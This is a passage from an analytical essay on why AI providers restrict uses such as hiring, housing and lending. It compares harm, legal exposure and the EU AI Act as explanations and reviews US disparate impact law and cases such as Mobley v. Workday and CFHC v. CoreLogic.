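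The law firm Baker Donelson told clients that OpenAI's October 2025 policy changes "essentially attempt to limit liability for the output" by warning users that it may be wrong and does not replace professional advice. It added that OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both fit closely with new state laws on AI in health care and therapy. FindLaw, the legal publisher, suggested that the update might let OpenAI's products answer with "a figurative nudge and a wink". Both were guessing at OpenAI's motives from the policy's text, and Baker Donelson wrote mainly about professional advice, not about hiring or housing.

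The obvious problem with this explanation is that people who lose a job or an apartment usually sue the deployer, and in those cases the provider has no liability to shift.

However, a provider has a great many customers, so small risks can add up. Suppose 10,000 employers screen applicants with tools built on one provider's model. Each year applicants sue 1% of those employers, and 2% of the suits also name the provider, which makes two suits a year. If the provider has a 5% chance of losing each suit, a loss costs $5 million and the defence costs $1 million, then its exposure is:

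*2 × (5% × $5,000,000 + $1,000,000) = $2,500,000 a year*

Most of this is the cost of defence. These numbers are invented, and $2.5 million is not much to a large AI company. But the exposure would be far higher if courts treated providers as Judge Lin has treated Workday so far, or if a single class action covered applicants to thousands of employers. Providers also know that people sometimes sue them directly. Baker Donelson mentions high-profile lawsuits against AI developers over chatbots used for companionship or therapy. Even a provider that never ends up in court can lose business if its customers keep getting sued.

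Two details in Anthropic's policy make more sense if the company was considering its own legal exposure. Customers have to disclose that they used AI, but not whose, so a rejected applicant may not know which provider to sue. The policy also exempts fixed rules from review. An employer can face a disparate impact claim over such a rule, but the provider can say that the employer wrote the rule and the model only applied it.

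A detailed policy can also create legal risk. A plaintiff could cite Anthropic's review requirement as proof that the company knew unreviewed decisions were dangerous, then ask why it did not enforce the requirement. A company that cared only about lawsuits might prefer a single sentence telling customers to obey the law, which is close to what xAI's January 2025 policy was.

On the exposure view, we would expect providers to be strictest where someone could plausibly sue the provider itself. They would relax their rules when such suits became harder to win, and leave harmful uses unrestricted if the victims had no legal claim. They would also care more about who is formally responsible for a decision than about whether human review improves it.

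### Borrowing from other lists

Copying a usage policy is easier than writing one. Klyman notes that many developers reuse other organizations' policies, making it less likely that anyone has carefully considered each provision. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used Meta's Llama 2 license. The policies of BigCode, BigScience and Databricks agreed on more than 90% of Klyman's categories.

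The policies of the largest American developers were much less alike, so those companies were probably not just copying one another. They do seem to have copied from legislators. The clearest source is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 5 bans certain uses of AI. Article 6 defines "high-risk" systems, which are legal but come with duties such as human oversight. This category covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products and, with some exceptions, the uses that Annex III lists under eight headings.

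Several of OpenAI's privacy rules closely resemble the bans in Article 5:

| OpenAI's policy prohibits | Article 5 prohibits | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | The same | Almost none |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on personal traits or profiling | The same | The Act exempts support for human assessments that already rest on verifiable facts |
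| Classifying people by social behavior, personal traits or biometric data | Social scoring, and inferring certain sensitive traits from biometric data | The Act bans social scoring only if it leads to certain kinds of unfair treatment |
| Real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces | The same, for law enforcement | The Act allows some exceptions, such as searching for missing people |
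| Facial recognition databases without the "data subject's" consent | Databases built by untargeted scraping of facial images | The Act's ban does not depend on consent |

The policies even use European legal terms, such as "data subject", which comes from EU data protection law. Anthropic's policy bans using biometric data to infer characteristics such as "trade union membership" and "religious or philosophical beliefs", and both phrases appear in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. Microsoft's exemption for tools that assess someone's involvement in a crime also follows the Act.

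The timing also fits this explanation. Anthropic announced its bans on biometric inference and emotion recognition in May 2024, two months after the European Parliament voted for the Act, and said it had considered "an evolving landscape of laws and regulations". In its changelog for January 29, 2025, four days before Article 5 took effect, OpenAI said it had clarified "prohibitions under applicable laws".

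OpenAI's twelve high-stakes areas resemble the Act less closely, but most of them have a counterpart:

| OpenAI's area | Closest part of the AI Act | What the Act covers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | Annex III, point 2 | Safety components of utilities, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure |
| Education | Annex III, point 3 | Admissions, assessment and exam monitoring |
| Housing | None | No heading of its own |
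| Employment | Annex III, point 4 | Recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring |
| Financial activities and credit | Annex III, point 5 | Creditworthiness and credit scores |
| Insurance | Annex III, point 5 | Risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance |
| Legal | Annex III, point 8 | Help for courts and dispute resolution bodies in applying the law |
| Medical | Annex III, point 5, and Article 6 | Eligibility for public health care, emergency triage and some medical devices |
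| Essential government services | Annex III, point 5 | Eligibility for public benefits and services |
| Product safety components | Article 6 | Safety components of certain regulated products |
| National security, intelligence and law enforcement | Annex III, point 6 | Law enforcement; the Act excludes national security |
| Migration | Annex III, point 7 | Migration, asylum and border control |

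The entry "product safety components" most strongly suggests that OpenAI drew on the Act, because Article 6 covers such components and they fit oddly in a list with housing and medicine. But OpenAI seems to have used the Act more as a checklist, without copying its definitions. OpenAI's list covers all insurance, for example, while Annex III covers only life and health insurance. The list also applies to customers outside Europe. If OpenAI only wanted to avoid European fines, it could have used the Act's definitions and applied them only where the Act applies.

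As Klyman points out, the Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on the models, but it does not specify which uses they must restrict. Restrictions can still reduce a provider's obligations. Under Article 25, a business that turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one takes over the legal duties that come with it. The original developer must still provide information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI allows these uses with human review, so its rule may not be clear enough for this exemption.

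### Why housing is on the list

Housing is the only area on OpenAI's list without a counterpart in either Article 6 or Annex III. The Act's preamble mentions housing as one thing credit scores affect, and government housing assistance can count as a public benefit. But a private landlord's choice of tenant has no entry of its own.

US law is a more likely source. The Fair Housing Act has prohibited discrimination by landlords and sellers since 1968. More recently, states have written lists that look a lot like the providers' lists. Virginia's 2021 privacy law lets people opt out of profiling for certain important decisions, including those about housing, lending, insurance, education, employment and health care. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as originally passed, defined "consequential decisions" by eight areas: education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance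 and legal services.

Removing critical infrastructure, product safety components, migration, and the security and law enforcement entry from OpenAI's list leaves exactly those eight areas. SpaceXSI's examples cover all of them except government services. The overlap could be a coincidence, since anyone listing important decisions would include most of the same areas. Colorado also cannot be where every provider got the idea, because Anthropic was already restricting housing decisions in 2023. Still, OpenAI's list appears to combine American and European categories.

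The list has hardly changed since. The October 2025 version, which Practice Source reposted, had thirteen areas. OpenAI has since combined law enforcement with national security and added intelligence, and the other eleven are the same.

### Reputation and customers

Providers may also restrict a use to protect their reputation. Klyman found that developers explicitly prohibited misinformation more often than child sexual abuse material, and took this as a sign that some of them respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 30 policies banned illegal content, which already covers child sexual abuse material. Much misinformation is legal, so developers have to name it to ban it. Still, concern for reputation is a more plausible reason to ban legal speech than fear of lawsuits.

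Customers can instead lead companies to loosen restrictions. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with militaries easier. In 2025 Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on political content after users complained that they blocked legitimate work such as policy research. It said it limited its high-risk requirements to consumer-facing uses because more businesses were using Claude. The company says it updates the policy each year partly in response to customer feedback.

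Customer pressure might also explain why Anthropic took automatically published media content off its high-risk list in 2026, a change that Rijo reports. A false article can damage someone's reputation and lead to a defamation suit, so neither harm nor legal exposure obviously explains the change. Publishers and marketers had a clear reason to want the requirement dropped. But this explanation is a guess, and Anthropic may instead have decided that its rules against disinformation were enough.

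Governments are unusual customers because they also make the law, and both Anthropic and OpenAI can give them exceptions. But according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. So customers don't decide everything, though the refusal doesn't show whether Anthropic cared more about harm or about its reputation. The two restrictions also don't concern jobs, loans or housing.

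The third explanation accounts better for which domains are on the lists than for what the policies require in each one. For example, the AI Act doesn't contain Anthropic's exemption for paying insurance claims, so somebody had to think about that clause. A defender could say that companies normally borrow the list, then work out the details when customers complain or a product team runs into a problem.

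If this explanation is right, the lists should change soon after influential new laws appear, even if neither harm nor the provider's legal exposure has changed. Entries should stay on the lists after the laws behind them weaken, because removing them takes effort and might attract bad publicity, whereas the exposure view predicts that providers would relax those rules. Large customers should also get exceptions more often than small ones, even for equally risky uses.

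### Why a match with the law proves little

A provider that only copies a law can still appear to follow harm, because legislators are often responding to harm. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act after landlords and lenders had shut Black families out of much of the housing market for decades. The preamble to the AI Act warns that hiring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination against women, older people and others.

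A provider that cared about harm might copy the same laws. Legislators have already held hearings and listened to victims, so using their lists saves the provider from repeating the research. A restriction that matches a law is therefore not evidence that the provider was indifferent to harm.

Several motives can also shape the same clause. A safety team might propose a rule on tenant screening after reading about wrongful rejections, a lawyer might rewrite it to match a statute, and a sales team might get an exception for a large customer. It would not make much sense to attribute the clause to just one of them.

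A provider's list can match an explanation's prediction without giving that explanation much support. As a rough illustration, suppose each of the three explanations starts with a one-in-three chance of being right. Suppose also that a provider would have a 90% chance of listing housing if it followed harm, 95% if it followed legal exposure, and 90% if it borrowed its list. Learning that a provider lists housing then raises the probability of the exposure explanation only from 33% to about 35%.

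Public benefits are more informative. Suppose a provider has an 80% chance of listing them if it followed harm or borrowed its list, but a 30% chance if it followed exposure. Learning that a provider lists benefits then lowers the probability of the exposure explanation to about 16% and raises each of the others to about 42%. This is decent evidence against exposure, but we can't tell from it whether the provider cared about people losing their benefits or copied the entry from Annex III.

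## Who can be held liable under US discrimination law

To judge whether restrictions follow legal exposure, we need to know who can sue whom over an automated decision. In the US, a rejected applicant's best claim is usually disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. Few employers or landlords set out to build a discriminatory algorithm, and even fewer leave proof that they did. The plaintiff also doesn't have to prove that the decision about her was wrong, which is one reason liability doesn't always match harm.

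### How the test works

Suppose an employer scores résumés with a model and interviews every applicant who scores above a cut-off. The model passes 600 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. A woman who missed the cut-off sues under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against employment discrimination.

She first has to identify a specific practice, and complaining that the employer hires too few women isn't enough. Identifying one can be hard with software, because she probably can't see which of several hundred signals lowered her score. A Title VII exception may help, because it lets her challenge the whole process if she shows that its parts can't be separated for analysis. In Mobley's age case, Judge Lin accepted the use of Workday's AI "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a single policy, according to *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026), a law review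 essay that favors holding vendors liable.

Next she has to show a disparity:

*women's pass rate ÷ men's pass rate = 42% ÷ 60% = 0.70*

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths (0.80) as evidence of disparate impact. The employer would have needed to pass 480 women to reach it. The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, so courts also ask whether the gap could be due to chance. The gap here is about eight standard errors, and courts usually look for two or three, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

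The two measures can give different results. If the employer had passed six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio would be 0.67, but a gap of that size often arises by chance in groups that small. If it had passed 60% of 100,000 men and 59% of 100,000 women, the ratio would be 0.98, well above the four-fifths threshold, but the gap would be more than four standard errors. Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period that Mobley's case covers, so even a tiny gap could be statistically significant.

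The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with "business necessity". Parsons Behle's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of requiring employees to be able to lift 100 pounds. This may exclude far more women than men, so the employer needs a good reason for it, which a moving company might have but an accounting firm wouldn't. In the résumé case, the employer would need evidence that people with higher scores do the job better. If that evidence is strong enough, the employer can win even though the gap is real.

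The applicant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the employer equally well with a smaller gap between men and women, and that the employer refused to adopt it. Suppose the model marks people down for breaks in employment, which are more common among women. Without that signal, it passes 590 men and 540 women, for a ratio of 0.92, and the new hires perform just as well. An employer that knew this and kept the old model would probably lose. Experts can test such alternatives fairly cheaply if the court gives them access to the model.

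None of these steps counts the people the system wrongly rejected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 600 of each are qualified, and the model never passes anyone who isn't. If it wrongly rejects 100 men and 100 women, it passes 500 of each. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 1.0, so the 200 qualified people it rejected have no disparity to sue over. If it instead wrongly rejects 30 men and 170 women, it passes 570 men and 430 women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. The employer could now face a lawsuit over the disparity, even though the number of people harmed is still 200.

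A disparity doesn't prove that the model made mistakes, either. A model that judged every applicant correctly could still produce the original ratio of 0.70 if a larger share of the men were qualified. That is why the employer can offer a justification.

### How the Supreme Court shaped the test

The test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII took effect in 1965, the company opened its better jobs to them but required new applicants for those jobs to have a high school diploma and pass two aptitude tests. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees hired before the requirements were doing the same jobs well without diplomas. The Court unanimously held that good intentions did not excuse requirements that excluded Black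 applicants and had not been shown to relate to job performance.

*Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989) made these claims much harder to win. At Alaskan salmon canneries, most of the unskilled workers were Filipino or Alaska Native, and most of the better-paid workers were white. The Court ruled 5–4 that this comparison proved little without data on who was qualified for the better jobs. Workers also had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity. Employers only had to offer evidence of a business reason for the practice, and workers then had to disprove it.

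Congress put the burden of proof back on employers in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Plaintiffs still had to identify a specific practice, unless the employer's decision process couldn't be separated into parts for analysis. The Act also let plaintiffs recover compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII, but only for intentional discrimination. A plaintiff who wins a disparate impact case can get back pay, a job, a change in the practice and legal fees, but no compensation for distress. This lowers the cost of losing in the exposure formula, at least for a single applicant's claim.

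The 1991 Act didn't change the age discrimination law in the same way. The Supreme Court allowed age-based disparate impact claims in 2005, but an employer can defeat one by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled that employees can bring these claims but job applicants cannot. The age claim that more than 15,000 people have joined against Workday would therefore fail in the states those courts cover.

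*Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) matters most outside employment and housing. Martha Sandoval sued Alabama for giving its driver's license exam only in English. She relied on rules under Title VI, which bars race and national origin discrimination by recipients of federal money, such as schools, hospitals, police departments and state benefits agencies. The Court ruled five to four that private people can sue under Title VI only over intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still enforce their own rules against disparate impact, though Chang notes that the Justice Department repealed its rules in December 2025.

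In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held, again by five to four, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A nonprofit had argued that a state agency was approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black neighborhoods and too few in white suburbs. The majority warned that a racial imbalance alone is not enough and that plaintiffs must show the defendant's policy caused it, which it called a "robust causality requirement." Lower courts disagree about how much this adds to what plaintiffs must prove, but causation has become a major obstacle to suing the companies that make screening software.

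These precedents still stand. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's approach to disparate impact unconstitutional. That opinion doesn't change Title VII or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

### Hiring software and the agent theory

The employer is the obvious defendant in a hiring case. But about a hundred employers had rejected Mobley, so it made sense for him to sue the software company, Workday, instead. Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions, however, and Workday was none of these in the ordinary sense.

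Mobley's lawyers made two arguments to get around this. The first was that Workday was an employment agency, which Lin rejected because nothing showed that it was recruiting candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). She accepted the second, that Workday counted as an employer under Title VII, which defines the term to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that Workday's software was allegedly "participating in the decisionmaking process" and not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

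The strength of this theory is debatable. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, supported Mobley in 2024 but has since withdrawn its guidance on AI in hiring. Also in 2024, the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to agencies about what an unclear law means. Workday has used that decision to attack the age claim. Chang argues that the agent theory is safe because it never depended on the EEOC. The word "agent" is in the statute, and when Congress leaves such a term undefined, courts use its traditional common-law meaning.

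Under the common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and subject to their control, but employers cannot see how Workday's model reaches a score, let alone direct it. Chang answers that employers can still switch features off, override the results or cancel the contract, and that a right to control counts even if nobody uses it. This is plausible, but the customers of nearly any software company have the same rights, so control can't distinguish Workday from the maker of a spreadsheet. The agency theory depends instead on whether the employer has handed over part of the decision.

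Workday has so far lost on the main legal questions. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026, Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants in other states because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that gaps in work history can stand in for disability. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday says its tools assess only qualifications.

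In early July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the age question immediately, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The next major decision will probably follow the March 2027 hearing on whether to break up the group of age plaintiffs. Workday has a reasonable chance of winning that decision, since the plaintiffs had to meet only a "low bar" to form the group, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

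Even if Workday wins, vendors may be liable under regulations California issued in October 2025. These define an employer's agent as anyone who exercises "a function traditionally exercised by the employer" on the employer's behalf, including through an automated system. This definition is close to Lin's reasoning but doesn't depend on her decision surviving an appeal.

The agent theory also gives vendors a legal reason to want human review. Chang discusses HiredScore, a Workday product that makes recommendations for recruiters to consider. Chang thinks the vendor should count as an agent if recruiters almost always follow the recommendations, but not if they treat them as one input among several. On this view, a vendor reduces its own legal exposure by making sure recruiters use their own judgment, even if they decide worse than the software would have.

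Anthropic's exclusion for fixed rules makes nearly the same distinction as Lin's ruling. Under her reasoning, software that applies an employer's criteria by rote doesn't make its seller an agent. This fits the exposure explanation well, although a company worried about bad judgment by its model might have made the same exclusion.

### Tenant screening

The two best-known lawsuits over tenant screening ended very differently. In one, Carmen Arroyo wanted to move to a larger apartment in her Connecticut building so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a traumatic brain injury in 2015, could live with her. In April 2016 the property manager, WinnResidential, rejected his application after CoreLogic's CrimSAFE product reported "Record(s) Found".

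The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. Arroyo did not learn this until December, and the charge was dropped the following spring. WinnResidential let Mikhail move in that June, fourteen months after turning him down. Arroyo sued CoreLogic, arguing that denying housing over criminal records has a disparate impact on Hispanic applicants.

She lost in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) at the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for Connecticut, New York and Vermont. The judges said that the Fair Housing Act doesn't exempt any type of defendant, so a screening company can be liable in principle. But a plaintiff has to show a "direct relation" between what the defendant did and the loss of housing, and showing that the loss was foreseeable isn't enough. WinnResidential, the landlord, had chosen which offenses mattered, how far back to look and whether to hide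 the details from its on-site staff, and it made the final decision. The court therefore concluded that WinnResidential, not CoreLogic, had caused the denial.

Arroyo also relied on an employment-law theory that a biased person can be responsible for a decision somebody else formally makes. The judges said this theory applies only when the decision-maker is a "mere conduit", and that WinnResidential had been applying its own policy. The Supreme Court had earlier held an employer liable after a manager relied on a biased supervisor's reports, and Chang cites that case to argue that hiring vendors should be liable. The disagreement stems partly from different facts, since CoreLogic's customers set the criteria, while Workday's customers allegedly leave much of the judgment to the software.

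The case shows how hard it can be to hold anyone responsible when a landlord relies on a screening company. WinnResidential had told a state commission that it didn't know the facts behind Mikhail's record because it trusted CoreLogic's reports. CoreLogic then avoided liability because the landlord was in charge of the decision. The Arroyos did eventually get the apartment and a settlement from the landlord.

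Other tenants may do worse. The Connecticut Fair Housing Center, an advocacy group that had joined the case, argued that CrimSAFE disadvantaged Black applicants. The court threw out its claim because spending money to oppose a company's practices doesn't give an organization the right to sue. The Arroyos are not African American, so no remaining plaintiff could make that argument. Tenants seldom know what a screening report contains, and groups like this one often bring such cases to court. The ruling makes claims less likely but doesn't change how many people lose apartments.

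The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, filed under the Biden administration, had supported the plaintiffs and urged the court to set the judgment aside.

In 2024, the tenant-screening company SafeRent settled a discrimination suit, *Louis v. SafeRent*, for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher, was turned down for a Massachusetts apartment in 2021 because of a low SafeRent score. She and other plaintiffs alleged that the score hurt Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied heavily on credit history and ignored that a voucher guarantees much of the rent. A federal judge let the main housing claims proceed in 2023. In the settlement, SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless independent experts had validated the score for them.

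Because SafeRent settled, the case doesn't establish that screening companies are liable. But SafeRent had designed its own scoring formula, whereas CoreLogic mostly filtered records by the landlord's criteria. A language model that tells a landlord which applicants look reliable does something closer to SafeRent's scoring than to CoreLogic's filtering. The Second Circuit's decision would therefore protect the model's maker less, though the maker would still have a better defense if the landlord read the applications and chose independently.

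### Credit-reporting claims against hiring vendors

Some plaintiffs have stopped relying on discrimination law. In January 2026 Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, which scores job candidates for large employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and similar California laws. Their lawyers include Jenny Yang, a former chair of the EEOC. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold compiles reports on applicants without giving the required notices or getting consent. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that Eightfold labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before any human reads their applications.

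Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that assembles information about people for decisions on jobs, loans, insurance or housing may count as a "consumer reporting agency". Such agencies must show people their files, investigate information they dispute and follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate. An employer must warn applicants before rejecting them because of such a report.

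Plaintiffs don't need to show a disparity between groups under this law, so it could help some of the 200 people in the earlier example. If the model rejected someone because it mixed up two people's work histories, that person could dispute the mistake. But the law covers notice and factual errors and mostly doesn't regulate bad judgment, so a company can follow all its rules and still give a good applicant a low score.

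For willful violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a court can award each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of how much money they lost. Damages for a class of a million applicants could therefore total between $100 million and $1 billion, before any punitive damages. In the CoreLogic case, the trial judge awarded $1,000 plus punitive damages over the company's handling of Arroyo's request for her son's file. The appeals court reversed that award too, because Arroyo had never sent valid proof of her legal authority to act for him.

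In April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it only sells software that employers use internally to analyze what applicants tell them (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). If the court accepts that argument, it should also cover a general-purpose model that scores only the résumé it is given. If the court rejects it, vendors that gather outside data will be the most exposed to liability.

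### Providers of general-purpose models

No US court appears to have held the provider of a general-purpose model liable for a deployer's decision about someone's job, loan or home. Eightfold may be the closest case technically because, according to Fox Rothschild's *When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), it uses its own large language model. But Eightfold sells a finished hiring product, so it knows what its customers will use it for, unlike OpenAI or Anthropic.

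Chang uses a defamation case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, to show the limit of the agent theory. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, got false claims about Mark Walters, and realized within about ninety minutes that they were false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. In Chang's view, OpenAI hadn't taken over any function from the journalist, who chose the question and judged the answer. The case has little direct bearing on discrimination, but a recruiter who reads Claude's comments on a résumé and makes up their own mind is in much the same position as the journalist.

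Developers who release a model's weights publicly are probably even less likely to be held liable. Chang argues that an employer that runs such a model itself has not delegated anything to the developer, so no agency relationship arises.

The harder case is an employer that pastes 500 applications into Claude and tells it to reject all but twenty. Under Lin's reasoning, the employer has handed over a traditional hiring function. Anthropic could reply that it never agreed to take this on, since its usage policy prohibits unreviewed rejections and an agent has to consent to the role. That reply might fail because, as Chang notes, an agent can show consent by simply performing the service, and Claude would have done the screening.

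If a vendor builds a screening product on Claude, Anthropic is one step further from the applicant than the vendor is. Under the Second Circuit's approach to causation in housing cases, this distance would be a strong defense. The vendor writes the prompts, the landlord sets the criteria, and someone on the landlord's staff makes the decision. A rule that requires human review strengthens that defense because it keeps a person between the model and the outcome.

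This is a better legal reason for the human-review rule than wanting to blame the customer, but it doesn't explain the whole list of domains. In several restricted domains, hardly anybody can bring the claim, so a provider gains little from such a defense.

### Liability by domain

Employment and housing have the clearest disparate impact law. Credit is less certain, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention disparate impact and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows such claims. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages. Orrick's *U.S. Supreme Court denies certiorari in discrimination case* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Court declined to hear a challenge to a Second Circuit mortgage ruling that dealt with disparate impact. This left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

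*Sandoval* blocks private disparate impact claims under Title VI against schools, benefits agencies and the police. Anthropic still restricts the use of AI in education and benefits decisions, and bans it in criminal justice decisions. If providers ranked domains by how easily people can bring disparate impact claims, criminal justice would be near the bottom. This mismatch is fairly good evidence against a simple version of the view that restrictions follow legal exposure, though police departments face other kinds of lawsuits, and a scandal over wrongful arrests could hurt a provider far more than a court case.

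The table covers federal law, and race discrimination in particular unless it says otherwise. Some states allow broader claims.

| Domain | Does disparate impact apply? | Who can sue? | Whom can they sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Yes, under Title VII. Courts disagree about age claims by applicants | Applicants, workers and the federal government | Employers, employment agencies and unions; vendors if courts accept the agent theory |
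| Housing | Yes, under the Fair Housing Act | Applicants, tenants and the federal government; advocacy groups only if the practice directly harms their own services | Landlords, sellers and others who directly cause the loss of housing, possibly including screening companies |
| Credit | Yes for mortgages; disputed for other loans | Borrowers and the federal government | Lenders |
| Insurance | No general federal rule; some courts apply the Fair Housing Act to home insurance | Homeowners in those cases; state regulators enforce most insurance law | Insurers |
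| Education | Not in private suits under Title VI | Students, for intentional discrimination; federal agencies | Schools and colleges that receive federal money |
| Health care | Disputed under the Affordable Care Act | Patients, most clearly for intentional discrimination; federal agencies | Hospitals, insurers and other providers of care that receive federal money |
| Public benefits | Not in private suits under Title VI | Recipients, for intentional discrimination or unfair procedures; federal agencies | State and local agencies and their officials, though immunity can block damages |
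| Policing | Not in private suits under Title VI | People whom the police stop or arrest, for intentional discrimination or other constitutional violations; the Justice Department | Cities, police departments and officers |

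## Whether the policies moved when federal liability shrank

Federal agencies spent 2025 and 2026 abandoning disparate-impact liability. If providers restrict AI in hiring and lending because of legal exposure, they should have relaxed those rules as the exposure fell. Anthropic narrowed its rules for about a year but reversed the change in November 2026, and the other large American providers don't seem to have loosened theirs. This counts somewhat against that explanation, though private plaintiffs could still sue throughout the period and several states were adding rules of their own.

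### What the agencies had told lenders and employers

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates consumer lending. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons or explain how to get them. In circular 2022-03, printed in the Federal Register (2022), the CFPB told lenders that this duty applies however complicated their model is, so a lender must not reject applicants using a model whose reasons it can't work out.

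The follow-up, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), dealt with lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. Suppose a model rejects someone because of their profession. The CFPB thought "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation, even if the lender believes the profession predicts income. Similarly, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop can't just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to give details such as the type of shop.

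The EEOC published two documents on hiring software. The first, from May 2022, was about disability. For example, a tool that scores recorded interviews might mark down an applicant with a speech impediment who could do the job well. The second, from May 2023, applied the four-fifths rule to algorithms and warned employers that they could be liable for tools a vendor had designed.

All four documents were guidance, which explains how an agency reads the law but doesn't bind anyone outside the agency. The CFPB wrote in both circulars that they did not "impose any legal requirements on external parties". Statutes are binding, as are regulations properly issued under them. The duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the CFPB's rules under that Act.

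Guidance can still affect legal exposure because it shows what an agency is likely to pursue. When an agency withdraws guidance, a claim may become less likely even though the chance of losing in court stays the same.

### How the agencies retreated

The EEOC took down its guidance on hiring algorithms in January 2025, soon after President Trump took office. On April 23 Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order directs agencies but can't amend the Civil Rights Act or the Fair Housing Act.

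The CFPB withdrew both of its circulars on May 12, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. It also withdrew a 2024 circular that had applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, products much like Eightfold's. The applicants suing Eightfold are now making a similar argument without the circular's support. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau's caveat that a withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

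On September 15, 2025, the EEOC told its offices to close nearly all complaints that rested only on disparate impact. Staff had until September 30 to close them and until October 31 to send the workers "right to sue" letters, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Each worker then had 90 days to sue.

A right to sue is of little use to an applicant who doesn't know why software rejected her. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, but an applicant usually has to find a lawyer and file a lawsuit before she can see them. These workers lost access to publicly funded investigations, according to an Associated Press story reprinted by MarketBeat. The memo therefore probably reduced the number of claims without changing the law or the number of people wrongly rejected.

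A later administration could restart the investigations, but it would take time. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth, reports that the EEOC also eliminated the jobs of many of the statisticians and labor economists who develop cases about algorithms.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which enforces the Fair Housing Act, moved more slowly. In September 2025 it decided to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. In January 2026 it proposed removing its disparate impact regulations (HUD, 2026), of which it had issued three versions since 2013. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* argues that disparate impact claims would still be possible but harder to bring,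 because courts would have to work out the details of the test themselves. HUD had not finalized the rule by mid-2026.

HUD also issued guidance that threatened to decertify state and local fair housing agencies. Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued over it in March 2026, according to Orrick's *Coalition of state attorneys general seek to block HUD’s fair housing policy changes* (2026). By September the states had agreed to drop the case, according to Law360's *States Drop Suit Over HUD's Fair Housing Funding Changes*.

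The Justice Department completed most of the retreat by repealing its Title VI rules in December 2025 and issuing an opinion against the EEOC's guidelines in June 2026. The main exception was lending, where the CFPB changed a binding regulation.

### The new rule on lending

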